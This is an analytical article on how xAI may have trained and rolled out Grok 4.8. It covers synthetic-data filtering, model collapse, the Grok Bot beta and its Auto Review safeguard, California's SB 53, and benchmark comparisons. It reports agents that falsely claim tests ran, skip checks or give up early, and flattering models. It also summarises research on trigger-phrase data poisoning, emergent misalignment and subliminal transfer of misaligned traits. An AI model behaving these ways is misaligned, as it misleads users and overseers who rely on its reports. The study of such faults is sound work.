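SpaceXAI reported strong performance and improved behaviour after SFT but gave no scores for that stage. The finished Grok 4.6 learned from Grok 4.5's output but still beat it on all ten published evaluations, including 57.5% to 47.1% on APEX-Agents and 65.9% to 54% on DeepSWE. The two models are the same size, so extra parameters can't explain the gains. The new examples may not explain them either, because xAI also lengthened the supplemental training run, improved the optimizer (the method that turns derivatives into parameter changes) and trained the model on a wide range of RL tasks.

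xAI has published no such account for Grok 4.8. It may have repeated the method with Grok 4.7 as the writer, used an early version of Grok 4.8, or had people rewrite the examples.

### Cleaning a dataset, step by step

Engineers usually remove duplicates first so that later checks have less to process. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near copies, a program splits each text into overlapping runs of a few words, then compares two texts by dividing the number of runs they share by the number of distinct runs in the pair. If the result is 80%, the team might keep only one of the two texts.

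In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Katherine Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about a tenth as often.

The same matching can find questions from public tests, which the model could otherwise answer from memory. Microsoft AI (2026) reports this kind of decontamination for the pretraining data of its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. But word matching misses reworded questions. Shuo Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions, and it scored about as well as GPT-4 on those tests. A model that has memorised a benchmark can produce such rewordings when it writes training examples, so xAI could unintentionally tune Grok for benchmarks, which Musk promised never to do.

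The next step is to check the answers. A program can run each code answer, but the tests have to cover the difficult cases. If no test list for the second-largest-number question contains repeated numbers, the faulty answer `sorted(numbers)[-2]` passes every test and stays in the dataset. Essays, plans and business documents have no such test, so developers often use a model to grade them.

An agent can reach a correct answer and still behave badly, for example by deleting a file it should have left alone or by reporting that it ran the tests when the log contains no test command. A simple program can catch the false report by searching the log. Detecting flattery, needless refusals and padding usually requires a model or a person to read the text.

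This step would have been especially important if xAI used Grok 4.7 to write examples for Grok 4.8. Grok 4.7 had habits of giving up early and skipping checks, and examples it wrote before xAI fixed them could pass those habits on, even with no length penalty in Grok 4.8's own training. Testing the answers would remove the tasks that Grok 4.7 had abandoned, but not those where it skipped its checks and happened to be right.

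Filtering changes the mix of subjects, so engineers have to rebalance it. In *AlpaGasus* (2023), Lichang Chen and colleagues used ChatGPT to grade the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset, which an OpenAI model had written, and kept the best 9,229. GPT-4 rated the answers of models trained on the smaller set better overall than those of models trained on the full set, and training the 7-billion-parameter version took 14 minutes instead of 80. But the filter removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of the whole set, and coding improved less than other subjects. A developer could respond by generating more coding examples or relaxing the filter for code.

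Finally, engineers fine-tune the same base model on the old data and on the new data, with the same settings, and compare the two resulting models on tasks that appear in neither dataset. Chunting Zhou and colleagues did this on a small scale in *LIMA* (2023). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 answers from a question-and-answer site, once with a quality filter and once without. ChatGPT graded the filtered version's answers at 3.83 out of 6 for helpfulness and the unfiltered version's at 3.33. Using up to 16 times as many examples of the same quality made no clear difference.

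For Grok, the comparison should ideally include some RL too, because the dataset that looks better right after SFT may not produce the better final model. If the comparison reveals a new fault, the team goes back to an earlier step.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 examples, of which 5% are bad. A filter catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly removes 5% of the good ones. That leaves 5,000 bad examples among 907,500, or about 0.55%.

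The developer might then run a second filter with the same error rates. How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first:

| Stage | Good examples | Bad examples | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 950,000 | 50,000 | 5% |
| After one filter | 902,500 | 5,000 | 0.55% |
| After a second filter with unrelated errors | 857,375 | 500 | 0.06% |
| After a second filter that misses the same bad examples | 857,375 | 5,000 | 0.58% |

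In the last row, the second filter makes the data slightly worse because it removes only good examples. This could happen if the same model writes and checks the examples. If the model treats `sorted(numbers)[-2]` as correct, it will probably approve it on every check. The developer is more likely to catch the mistake by running the code or using a checker from a different model family.

The good examples that a filter removes also matter. The first filter discards 92,500 examples, of which 47,500 are good. If it misclassifies unusual work as bad, hard tasks will lose a larger share of their good examples than other tasks. Suppose there are 50,000 good hard examples and the filter removes 20,000 of them. It has then removed 40% of the good hard examples but only about 3% of the other good ones.

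People can estimate these error rates by reading a random sample, though a small one gives only a rough estimate. In 1,000 of the examples that the first filter keeps, readers should expect to find five or six bad ones, but they might easily find three or nine.

Whether 5,000 leftover errors are harmful depends on how alike they are. Unrelated mistakes mostly pull the model in different directions, but consistent ones can affect it even when they are rare. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) planted 250 documents in pretraining data, each with the same trigger phrase followed by gibberish. That was enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in a prompt, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers made those documents alike on purpose, but ordinary faults can be consistent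 too, for example if every record of one accounting tool contains the same wrong command.

### When a model's own output improves it

A model can learn from text it wrote itself because the filter adds information about which of its attempts were right. If a model solves a task in 30% of its attempts, eight attempts will include at least one success about 94% of the time. Training on the successes makes the model produce them more often.

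Eric Zelikman and colleagues tested this in *STaR* (2022) with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They proceeded as follows:

1. The model wrote out its reasoning and chose an answer.
2. The researchers kept the reasoning if the answer was right.
3. If it was wrong, they showed the model the right answer and asked for reasoning that led to it.
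4. They fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the reasoning they had kept, and repeated the process with the improved model.

Accuracy reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% when the researchers trained GPT-J directly on the answers and 36.6% when they only gave it a few worked examples in the prompt. On school maths problems, the method reached 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for direct training.

The filter in *STaR* checks only the final answer. Each everyday-knowledge question has five options, so a random guess passes the filter a fifth of the time. Some of the reasoning the model learned from must therefore have been wrong, but the gains were still large.

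DeepSeek used a similar loop at a much larger scale for its reasoning model R1 in 2025. It had a version of the model from partway through RL attempt many problems, and kept about 600,000 correct solutions that didn't mix languages or ramble. It then added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, fine-tuned the base model on the whole set, and ran RL again. This is the closest published parallel to xAI's method for Grok 4.6, and good evidence that a leading developer can make the loop work, at least where programs can check most of the answers.

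### Model collapse, and why original data prevents it

The loop can fail badly if developers neither filter the output nor keep the original data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it generate a new dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. The ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours when given a passage about medieval architecture.

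Rare material disappears first. If a useful technique appears in one of every 1,000 examples, a new set of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of leaving it out. The next model then isn't trained on the technique and can't pass it on. Each model also makes small errors, which become part of the training data for later models.

Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when they kept 10% of the original data in every generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested both replacing the old data with each new generation's output and adding that output to all the earlier data. In language models of up to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, error grew when they replaced the data and stayed roughly level or fell when they accumulated it.

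They also proved a version of this for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If E is the error after training once on real data, then after n generations:

error with replacement = n × E

error with accumulation ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

After ten generations, the error is 10E with replacement and at most about 1.55E with accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.64E, however many generations follow. This result assumes that developers can keep storing and training on all the old data, which makes each generation more expensive than the last.

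xAI's regeneration of SFT examples looks more like replacement than accumulation, since Grok 4.5 rewrote the trajectories. But the tasks probably came from elsewhere, a filter removed some of the errors, and the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text in pretraining. One round of this is very unlikely to cause collapse. A gradual loss of variety is more plausible if xAI regenerates its examples for every release, because unusual but good ways of working are also the ones a filter is most likely to reject.

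New human data would help prevent that. Latent Space reported that on the day Grok 4.6 came out, Musk said xAI planned to give Grok 4.7 supplemental training on SpaceX's internal data. Engineering records from a rocket company contain problems and solutions that no earlier Grok could have written, although they cover a narrow range of subjects.

### Traits that spread beyond the examples

A dataset can also change behaviour that its examples don't mention. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Some, for example, praised harming people or letting AI rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

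When users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the same flawed code didn't have this effect. The apparent intention behind the code mattered, so a filter that looks only for incorrect code can miss what makes an example dangerous.

All of the fine-tuning data in that experiment was bad, compared with 0.55% in the filter example. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) mixed good and bad examples and found that broad misalignment generally appeared once the share of bad data reached between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject. They largely reversed the misalignment by training on a few hundred good examples. A carefully filtered SFT set is therefore unlikely to cause broad misalignment by itself. The risk is higher in a narrower stage of training, such as a brief fine-tune on data from one faulty source.

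Filtering gives even less protection against subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that seems unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

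Harmful traits passed through in the same way. The researchers took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, had it write numbers, and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of the researchers' questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from normal models. Models asked to find the hidden trait in the data couldn't do so reliably.

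The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. If both models start from the same parameters and the teacher has moved a small distance from them, a small enough training step toward the teacher's outputs, on any subject, can't move the student's parameters away from the teacher's and generally moves them closer. This result doesn't apply to a student with different starting parameters, so imitating the teacher's numbers teaches it little beyond the numbers.

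Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 appear to meet the condition because they share a base. Grok 4.6 could therefore have inherited quirks that the model-based checks could not detect. However, its longer supplemental training run had moved it away from the shared starting point, which may have weakened the effect. Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025) also found that subliminal learning is fragile and that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. xAI's use of several harnesses and effort levels could have had a similar result, but nobody has tested this on Grok.

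Grok 4.8 is less exposed to hidden traits from its predecessors. If Musk's parameter counts are right, it can't be Grok 4.6 or Grok 4.7 with more training, and a new base trained from scratch would start from different parameters. The risk could return if xAI built Grok 4.8 by expanding a smaller model, as developers sometimes do, because that would carry over part of the old starting point. xAI could also have used an early Grok 4.8 to write the revised examples, in which case teacher and student would have the same base. Ordinary faults, such as skipped checks, can spread without a shared base, because a model can learn them by copying its training examples.

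## The soft rollout to Grok Bot users

Musk chose Grok Bot users to try Grok 4.8 first. A soft rollout, in which a developer gives a new model to a limited group before general release, normally limits the harm from faults that earlier tests missed. Limiting harm is harder with Grok Bot because it sends email, changes business records and buys things.

### What Grok Bot can do

Grok Bot began as an internal prototype that xAI's staff used for sales, marketing, office work and bug fixes, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026). At the start of the August beta, only subscribers to three of the more expensive plans could use it. xAI opened it to large companies on 3 September, and SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) reported that thousands of organisations were already using it.

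Version 1.0 of Grok Bot came out on 2 November, according to SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), and xAI dropped the beta label. Eight days later, when companies were already using the product every day, Musk promised its users access to Grok 4.8, which was still unfinished. SpaceXSI's *Meet Grok Bot* lists plans at $30, $100 and $200 a month, depending mainly on how much work the Bots do. Some older plans for Cursor, an AI code editor, also include Grok Bot, and its users sign in with Cursor accounts.

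A user can create several Bots and give each a job. The Bots share one cloud computer, including its files and logins, and keep working when the user's laptop is closed. A Bot usually acts as the signed-in user and can reach whatever that person can, according to SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security*. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) lists Salesforce, Notion and GitHub among the applications a Bot can work in. Bots can also connect to QuickBooks accounts and the personnel system Workday. xAI's staff have used Bots to update customer records from call transcripts and process invoices that arrived in Gmail.

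A Bot can listen to a Google Meet, Zoom or Microsoft Teams call, write in the chat and do follow-up work. Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* make the customer responsible for notifying the other participants and getting their consent.

The main safeguard is Auto Review, a separate AI model that checks a Bot's actions before they run. It can let an action through, block it, or ask the user first. Most actions run without a question, according to SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*. The rules for email from a Bot's own address show how this works:

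- When a user asks for an email in chat, the Bot sends it as soon as Auto Review allows.
- When a scheduled routine or an incoming message prompts the email, it waits as a draft until the user presses Send.
- A forwarded email, or one with an attachment that Auto Review can't fully read, always waits for approval.

Auto Review also ignores requests in emails and web pages in judging what the user wants, which makes it harder for outsiders to give a Bot orders that way. But it doesn't check every side effect, and users can switch it off unless their employer prevents this. A Bot can also enter a saved payment card at checkout without asking about each payment.

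### What followed the promise

Musk promised access later in the week of 10 November, which ended on Sunday 15 November. xAI may have met that deadline, but the available accounts don't include when access began, how many people received it or how xAI chose them.

Big Hat Group, relying on AI Shift News and The Grid Finance, reported that several variants of Grok 4.8 were in beta through Grok Bot by 29 November. Schock gave a similar account on 6 December, relying on TestingCatalog. Neither traces the variants to a post by Musk or to an xAI document. The closest thing to first-hand support is Musk's October remark about an especially fast variant for simple requests. The newest text model in xAI's developer release notes was still Grok 4.7.

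I think some kind of test was probably under way by late November, because Musk had announced one and several outlets then described it. But those outlets may all have been repeating one another.

Users can't settle the question by trying the product. According to SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions*, last updated on 12 November, Grok Bot chooses a model for each task, may choose another company's model, and doesn't show which it used. The page mentions that some tasks go to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so someone who credited Grok 4.8 with unusually good work that week might have been looking at Claude's. Asking the Bot which model it is wouldn't help either, because language models often get their own names wrong.

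Subscribers to the $200 plan would be an obvious test group, since xAI promises them the earliest access to new models. But SpaceXSI states that "users cannot be routed to or away from a particular model". Read literally, this would rule out a test on selected users. It more likely means that customers can't request or refuse a model, in which case some may have tested Grok 4.8 without knowing it.

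### How a staged release works

A developer usually widens access to a new model in steps:

1. Employees use it for their own work. They report faults in detail, but their tasks are not typical of customers' tasks.
2. The developer sends it a small share of real requests, perhaps 1%, and picks them at random so that they resemble the rest.
3. Engineers compare its results with those of the old model over the same days. They look at how often tasks succeed, how often users correct the work, and what each task costs.
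4. If the results are good, the developer raises the share in stages. If they are bad, it sends all requests back to the old model.

The last step can take only minutes, because the models run on the developer's servers and users don't have to install anything. It helps to decide beforehand which results would lead to a withdrawal, because a team that has waited months for a model will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

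Comparing the models over the same days matters because the product keeps changing. Big Hat Group reported that xAI updated Grok Bot in late November so that one Bot in Slack could hand work to another. If xAI had compared Grok 4.8's results after that update with Grok 4.7's results before it, the update could have made either model look better.

xAI tested Grok 4.1 in this way a year earlier. It sent early versions of the model a growing share of live traffic on grok.com, X and its phone apps without telling users, according to The Tech Outlook's *Grok 4.1 Rolls Out to All Users* (2025). This lasted from 1 to 14 November 2025. In blind comparisons, where people judged two answers without knowing which model wrote which, they preferred Grok 4.1 to the model then in use 64.78% of the time, as reported in The Day After AI's *Grok 4.1 Launch*. xAI released it to everyone three days after the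 test ended.

Grok 4.8 has taken longer. If access began in the promised week, the test had lasted at least three weeks by 6 December, and xAI had still not announced a general release. The precedent also had the advantage of involving a chatbot, which can write two answers to one question and let the user pick. Many Grok Bot tasks, such as paying an invoice, should be done only once, so xAI would have to give some to each model and compare the two groups.

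### How many comparisons a test needs

If two models are equally good, users should prefer the new one in about 50% of blind comparisons. To tell a true preference rate from 50%, a developer needs roughly this many:

comparisons = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ (preference rate − 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets the confidence at 95%, which means a test of two equal models will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. The 0.25 measures how much individual choices vary when the odds are even.

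| True preference for the new model | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 64.78% | 90 |

With 4,900 comparisons, chance moves the result by about 0.7 percentage points in a typical test. The developer would therefore accept a difference as real only if the new model won at least 51.4% of the comparisons. A model with a true win rate of 52% would reach that threshold in about 80% of tests.

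Grok 4.1's lead was so large that even a small test would have detected it. A lead that large is less likely between two good models on routine office work, where both will often succeed.

The formula is valid only if every comparison is independent, and comparisons by one person usually aren't. Someone who likes short answers will keep choosing the terser model. If each user makes 10 comparisons and the correlation between one user's choices is 0.1, the developer needs 1.9 times as many comparisons, or about 9,300.

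Testing several variants requires even more comparisons. If four variants are all exactly as good as the old model, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will appear different. A stricter threshold brings that chance back to 5%, but each variant then needs about 7,000 comparisons.

xAI may have to split Grok Bot tasks between two groups, which takes even more tasks. It would need about 6,000 for each model to tell a success rate of 82% from one of 80%. That is a lot for a small test group, but not for a product with thousands of business customers.

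Even if Grok 4.8 completes 10,000 tasks without a serious failure, the developer can rule out only failure rates above about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. A rate of 0.03% would mean 300 serious failures in a million tasks. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 tasks is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%.

The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million tasks without a failure. Splitting the 10,000 tasks evenly among four variants would leave each with 2,500 and raise its limit to 0.12%. These figures assume that people notice every failure, and the limit doubles if they notice only half.

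### What users' preferences miss

People often prefer a model that agrees with them, even when it shouldn't. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. In tests before the release, a small share of users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release.

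Grok 4.1 may have gained from a milder version of this. It answered emotional prompts at greater length and with more melodrama and sympathy than the previous model, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. xAI's own model card put Grok 4.1's rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, at 19% to 23%, depending on the version, up from 7% for Grok 4. This shows that a model can win a preference test while getting worse on sycophancy, but it doesn't prove that flattery produced the 64.78%, because xAI had improved other things as well.

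A developer can test for flattery separately by asking a question twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a wrong opinion. If the answer changes to match the opinion, the model is flattering the user. In Grok Bot, the equivalent might be a Bot that reports a task as finished because the user wants it to be. The user would probably rate that report highly until somebody checked the work.

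Users also can't judge behavior they don't see. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a security researcher found xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, uploading far more of customers' code than its tasks required. Someone comparing two answers from Grok Build would have judged the code it wrote without knowing about the uploads. The cause may have been the program around the model rather than the model itself, but a preference test would miss the problem either way.

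The uploads appeared to stop soon after the researcher published, without users installing anything, and xAI promised to delete the data. Customers whose code contained passwords still had reason to change them. xAI could withdraw Grok 4.8 just as quickly, but customers would still have to deal with anything the model had already done.

### Why start with an agent?

Grok Bot is useful for finding faults in a model that xAI trained for long tasks. A chatbot user may ask only one question, but a Bot might read an inbox, compare invoices with orders, update a spreadsheet and write to a supplier. It could lose track at any of these steps or give up early, as Grok 4.7 did before xAI corrected it. The results are also easier to check than an essay, since an invoice either matches its order or doesn't. Each time a user denies an action, xAI learns of a possible mistake.

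Long tasks also make a test more informative. If a typical task takes 100 actions, 10,000 tasks test a million actions, and finding no serious failures would put an upper limit on the failure rate of about three per million actions. The same number of one-answer chats would test only 10,000 answers.

The drawback is that mistakes have real consequences. If a chatbot gets an invoice total wrong, the user can catch it before paying, but a Bot may already have sent the payment. SpaceXSI warns that an approval doesn't reverse work already done. Some of the people affected never chose to use Grok Bot, such as a supplier who receives an email or a colleague on a video call.

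Customers would also struggle to find the cause. Large companies can have Cursor record their Bots' actions for 90 days, but the setting is off by default and smaller teams don't have it. Since xAI doesn't say which model handled a task, a company that found a damaged customer record couldn't tell whether Grok 4.8 was responsible.

xAI could lower the risk by having Grok 4.8 propose actions while Grok 4.7 did the real work. Engineers could compare the two without touching anyone's account, but only for the first few steps, because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. To test whole tasks, xAI could limit Grok 4.8 to reading and drafting, or use copies of business software filled with invented data. Real accounts are still the best test of whether the model copes with real mess, so they should come last. Whether xAI took any of these precautions is unknown.

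### Does a limited beta count under California law?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Unless a federal law or a court order has since suspended it, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and RL. xAI hasn't published the number of operations used to train Grok 4.8. But the cluster of 220,000 GPUs that Musk described would pass the threshold in about 19 days if all of it trained one model, even at the leaked MFU of 11%. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2025) accepts that the act covers it and says the framework complies.

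The act requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the developer's primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

Use by xAI's own staff is therefore not deployment, although large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It is less clear whether a beta with customers counts as deployment, because that depends on the beta's purpose. A small beta can still count, since the definition sets no minimum number of users.

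xAI could argue that it gave Grok 4.8 to a few Bot users to find faults, and Musk's plan for one or two weeks of polishing afterwards supports this. The argument would be strong if those users had volunteered to test the model and report back. It is much weaker if xAI sent ordinary customers' paid work to Grok 4.8 without telling them, because those customers were using a product, and nearly every developer also learns something from its customers. In that case I think the beta probably counts as deployment and xAI owed a report when the first customer's task reached the model. A court could disagree, since the act doesn't explain how to weigh two purposes against each other.

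Neither Big Hat Group nor Schock mentions a transparency report for Grok 4.8. If xAI published none, it relied on the exception, had not yet given outsiders access, or broke the law. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

A report would answer some of the open questions about the rollout, because it must give the model's release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. SpaceX's revenue puts xAI well above that threshold. But the act doesn't require ordinary benchmark scores or a description of the training software, so xAI could comply without giving any evidence about the rewrite.

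## How to tell whether Grok 4.8 differs from Grok 4.7, and why

Musk called Grok 4.8 a major departure from Grok 4.7. Anyone who can run the same tasks on both models can check that. Finding out why they differ will be much harder, because xAI changed the model's size, the software and the SFT data at the same time.

### How good Grok 4.7 was

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.7 in September with results on seven tests. The effort setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

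| Test | Grok 4.7, xhigh effort | Grok 4.6, high effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, max effort | Fable 5.1, max effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0, coding | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1, coding | 71.0% (at high effort) | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| EEBench, electrical engineering | 64.0% | 53.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| AA Briefcase v1.1, office work | 1,657 | 1,546 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, terminal work | 38.0% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
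| Harvey, legal work | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional, clinical reasoning | 56.7% | 48.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 beat Grok 4.6 on all seven tests, but on six of them it ran at a higher effort setting. On DeepSWE, the only test where both used the same setting, it scored 5.8 points higher. Grok 4.7 trailed Fable 5.1 on four tests, including by almost 20 points on terminal work. Deutscher noted that it also lost to OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra on EEBench. CursorBench isn't independent, because SpaceX owns Cursor, which developed it.

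SpaceXAI advertised Grok 4.7 as half the price of comparable models. That is roughly true per token, since Grok 4.7 costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, against $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Grok 4.7 writes a lot. According to Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026), Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $3.74 per task at the xhigh setting, compared with $1.86 for Grok 4.6 at its default setting, high. With both models on high, Grok 4.7 cost 47% more, or about $2.73 per task. The new model therefore accounts for less than half of the increase, and the higher setting for the rest.

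SpaceXAI said Grok 4.7 had an entirely new set of safeguards and was the strongest model it had tested at refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). The model came first on LatchBio's biosafety benchmark with 62.4%. On HackerBench, SpaceXAI's own test of cybersecurity requests, it let through 3.3% of the risky prompts.

SpaceXAI also said that Grok 4.7 rarely blocked legitimate security work, but it gave no rate. That rate matters because a model can get a low score for risky prompts by refusing nearly everything. The 3.3% rate is also less reassuring against a persistent attacker, because it applies to a single prompt. If each rewording had an independent 3.3% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 would succeed at least once about 49% of the time. The announcement has no figures for honesty or sycophancy.

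### Grok's position in November

Artificial Analysis replaced its Intelligence Index with a harder version, v5, on 27 October. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the top five places in the first results, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with a score of 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the testers included Grok 4.7, it must have scored 50 or lower.

The top-ranked models have changed since then. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second.

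| Model | Index v5 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Above 62 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 50 |
| Grok 4.7 (October, inferred) | 50 or lower |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | 46 |

Grok had been much closer in August, when Grok 4.6 was two points behind the leader. It was also on the cost frontier, meaning no other model scored as high for less money. In November, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models there.

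Part of the wider gap may come from the new tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was three points behind the leader on the previous version of the index and 12 behind on v5. Measured costs also changed. Artificial Analysis put Grok 4.6 at $0.84 per task in August and later at $1.86, although its token prices hadn't changed. Comparing Grok 4.8's score on v5 with Grok 4.7's score on an older version would measure changes in both the index and the model.

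### Four claims to test

"A major departure" could mean that Grok 4.8 is more capable, is faster or cheaper, behaves differently, or is safer. A tester should examine each claim separately and decide beforehand which results would count against it.

| Claim | What to measure | What to keep the same | Result against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable | Share of unpublished tasks solved | Effort, tools, cost limit | No gain at equal cost per task |
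| Faster or cheaper | Time and money per solved task | Tasks, effort, time of day | Equal or higher time and cost |
| Different in behaviour | Rates of giving up, skipping checks, false reports and guessing | Prompts, agent harness | Differences no larger than between two runs of Grok 4.7 |
| Safer | Harmful requests answered and legitimate ones refused | Prompts, jailbreak methods | More harmful answers, or as many with more needless refusals |

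The effort setting matters most for the first claim. On index v5, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at its maximum, for about ten times the cost. That 23-point gap is more than four times the five-point gap between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. If xAI compares Grok 4.8 at its highest setting with Grok 4.7 at its default, it could report a large gain even if the models are equally good. A fair tester would run both models at several settings and compare their scores at the same cost.

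A model cannot answer unpublished tasks from memory. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private tests in September to prevent gaming, and 60% of v5 relies on private tests or hidden answers.

Chance also affects the result. FrontierCode 2.0, one of the tests in v5, has 132 coding tasks. Suppose Grok 4.8 solves 20 that Grok 4.7 fails, Grok 4.7 solves eight that Grok 4.8 fails, and both solve or both fail each of the other 104. Grok 4.8 then leads by 12 tasks, or nine percentage points. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 4% of the time. A lead of two or three points on such a test would be very weak evidence that Grok 4.8 is better.

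The useful measure of cost is the price per solved task. A model that costs $3 per attempt and solves half of its tasks costs $6 per solved task. Another that costs $4 per attempt and solves 80% costs $5 per solved task, so the second is cheaper. Grok 4.8 could keep the same token prices and still become more expensive to use, as Grok 4.7 did.

Grok's behaviour can change without xAI intending it. In its July review of Grok 4.5, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that larger models commonly have more knowledge but are also more confident in it. Grok 4.8 might therefore answer more factual questions correctly but also guess more often when it lacks the answer. A tester who uses a harness other than Grok Bot may also see behaviour that Grok Bot's users don't, because SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.7 to work natively in Grok Bot.

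Safety tests have to separate the model's behavior from the effect of the filters around it. If xAI uses the same filters for Grok 4.8 and Grok 4.7, the two products may block the same requests even if the new model is more willing to answer them. A more capable model can also do more damage with the requests that get through, so the risk could rise even if the rate stayed at 3.3%.

Testers should record Grok 4.7's results while the model is still available. xAI ended API access to an older coding model, grok-build-0.1, on 19 November, according to reporting collected by Big Hat Group. If xAI retires Grok 4.7 soon after releasing Grok 4.8, nobody outside the company will be able to run a new test on both.

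### Why a better score wouldn't prove that the rewrite worked

Suppose Grok 4.8 scores 57 on v5 and Grok 4.7 scores 50. The larger model alone could explain the seven-point difference, but so could the revised SFT examples, a longer RL run, better RL tasks or newer pretraining text. In a statement reported by EconoTimes, Musk described both the software and the data but didn't estimate how much either contributed.

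Grok 4.6's gain over Grok 4.5 raised the same problem. Those two models were the same size, but SpaceXAI published no scores that would separate the causes of the gain.

A disappointing score would be just as hard to interpret. The new software could have a numerical fault that cancelled the benefit of a larger model, or the new examples could be poor even if the software works well.

### Five runs that would separate the causes

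xAI could find out by changing one thing at a time. It already has the base models of Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.8, so it would only need to repeat SFT and RL. The scores here are invented to show how the comparison works, and one update means one change to the parameters during RL.

| Run | Base model | SFT data | RL and inference software | RL updates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grok 4.7 | Old | Old | 1,000 | 50 |
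| 2 | Grok 4.8 | Old | Old | 1,000 | 53 |
| 3 | Grok 4.8 | New | Old | 1,000 | 55 |
| 4 | Grok 4.8 | New | New | 1,000 | 55 |
| 5 | Grok 4.8 | New | New | 1,900 | 57 |

Going from run 1 to run 2, the new base adds three points. The new data add two more in run 3. Run 4 does the same training as run 3 on the new software, and the score stays the same, which is what engineers should expect from a correct translation. (A small rise would be possible if the new programs match each other better than JAX and SGLang did. A fall would suggest a fault.)

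Run 5 takes the same GPU time as run 3. If the new software completes each RL cycle 1.9 times faster, as in the earlier example where generation became three times faster, xAI can run 1,900 updates in that time instead of 1,000. The last two points come from this extra training. Without run 4, xAI couldn't tell whether the software had changed what the model learned from each update or had only allowed more updates.

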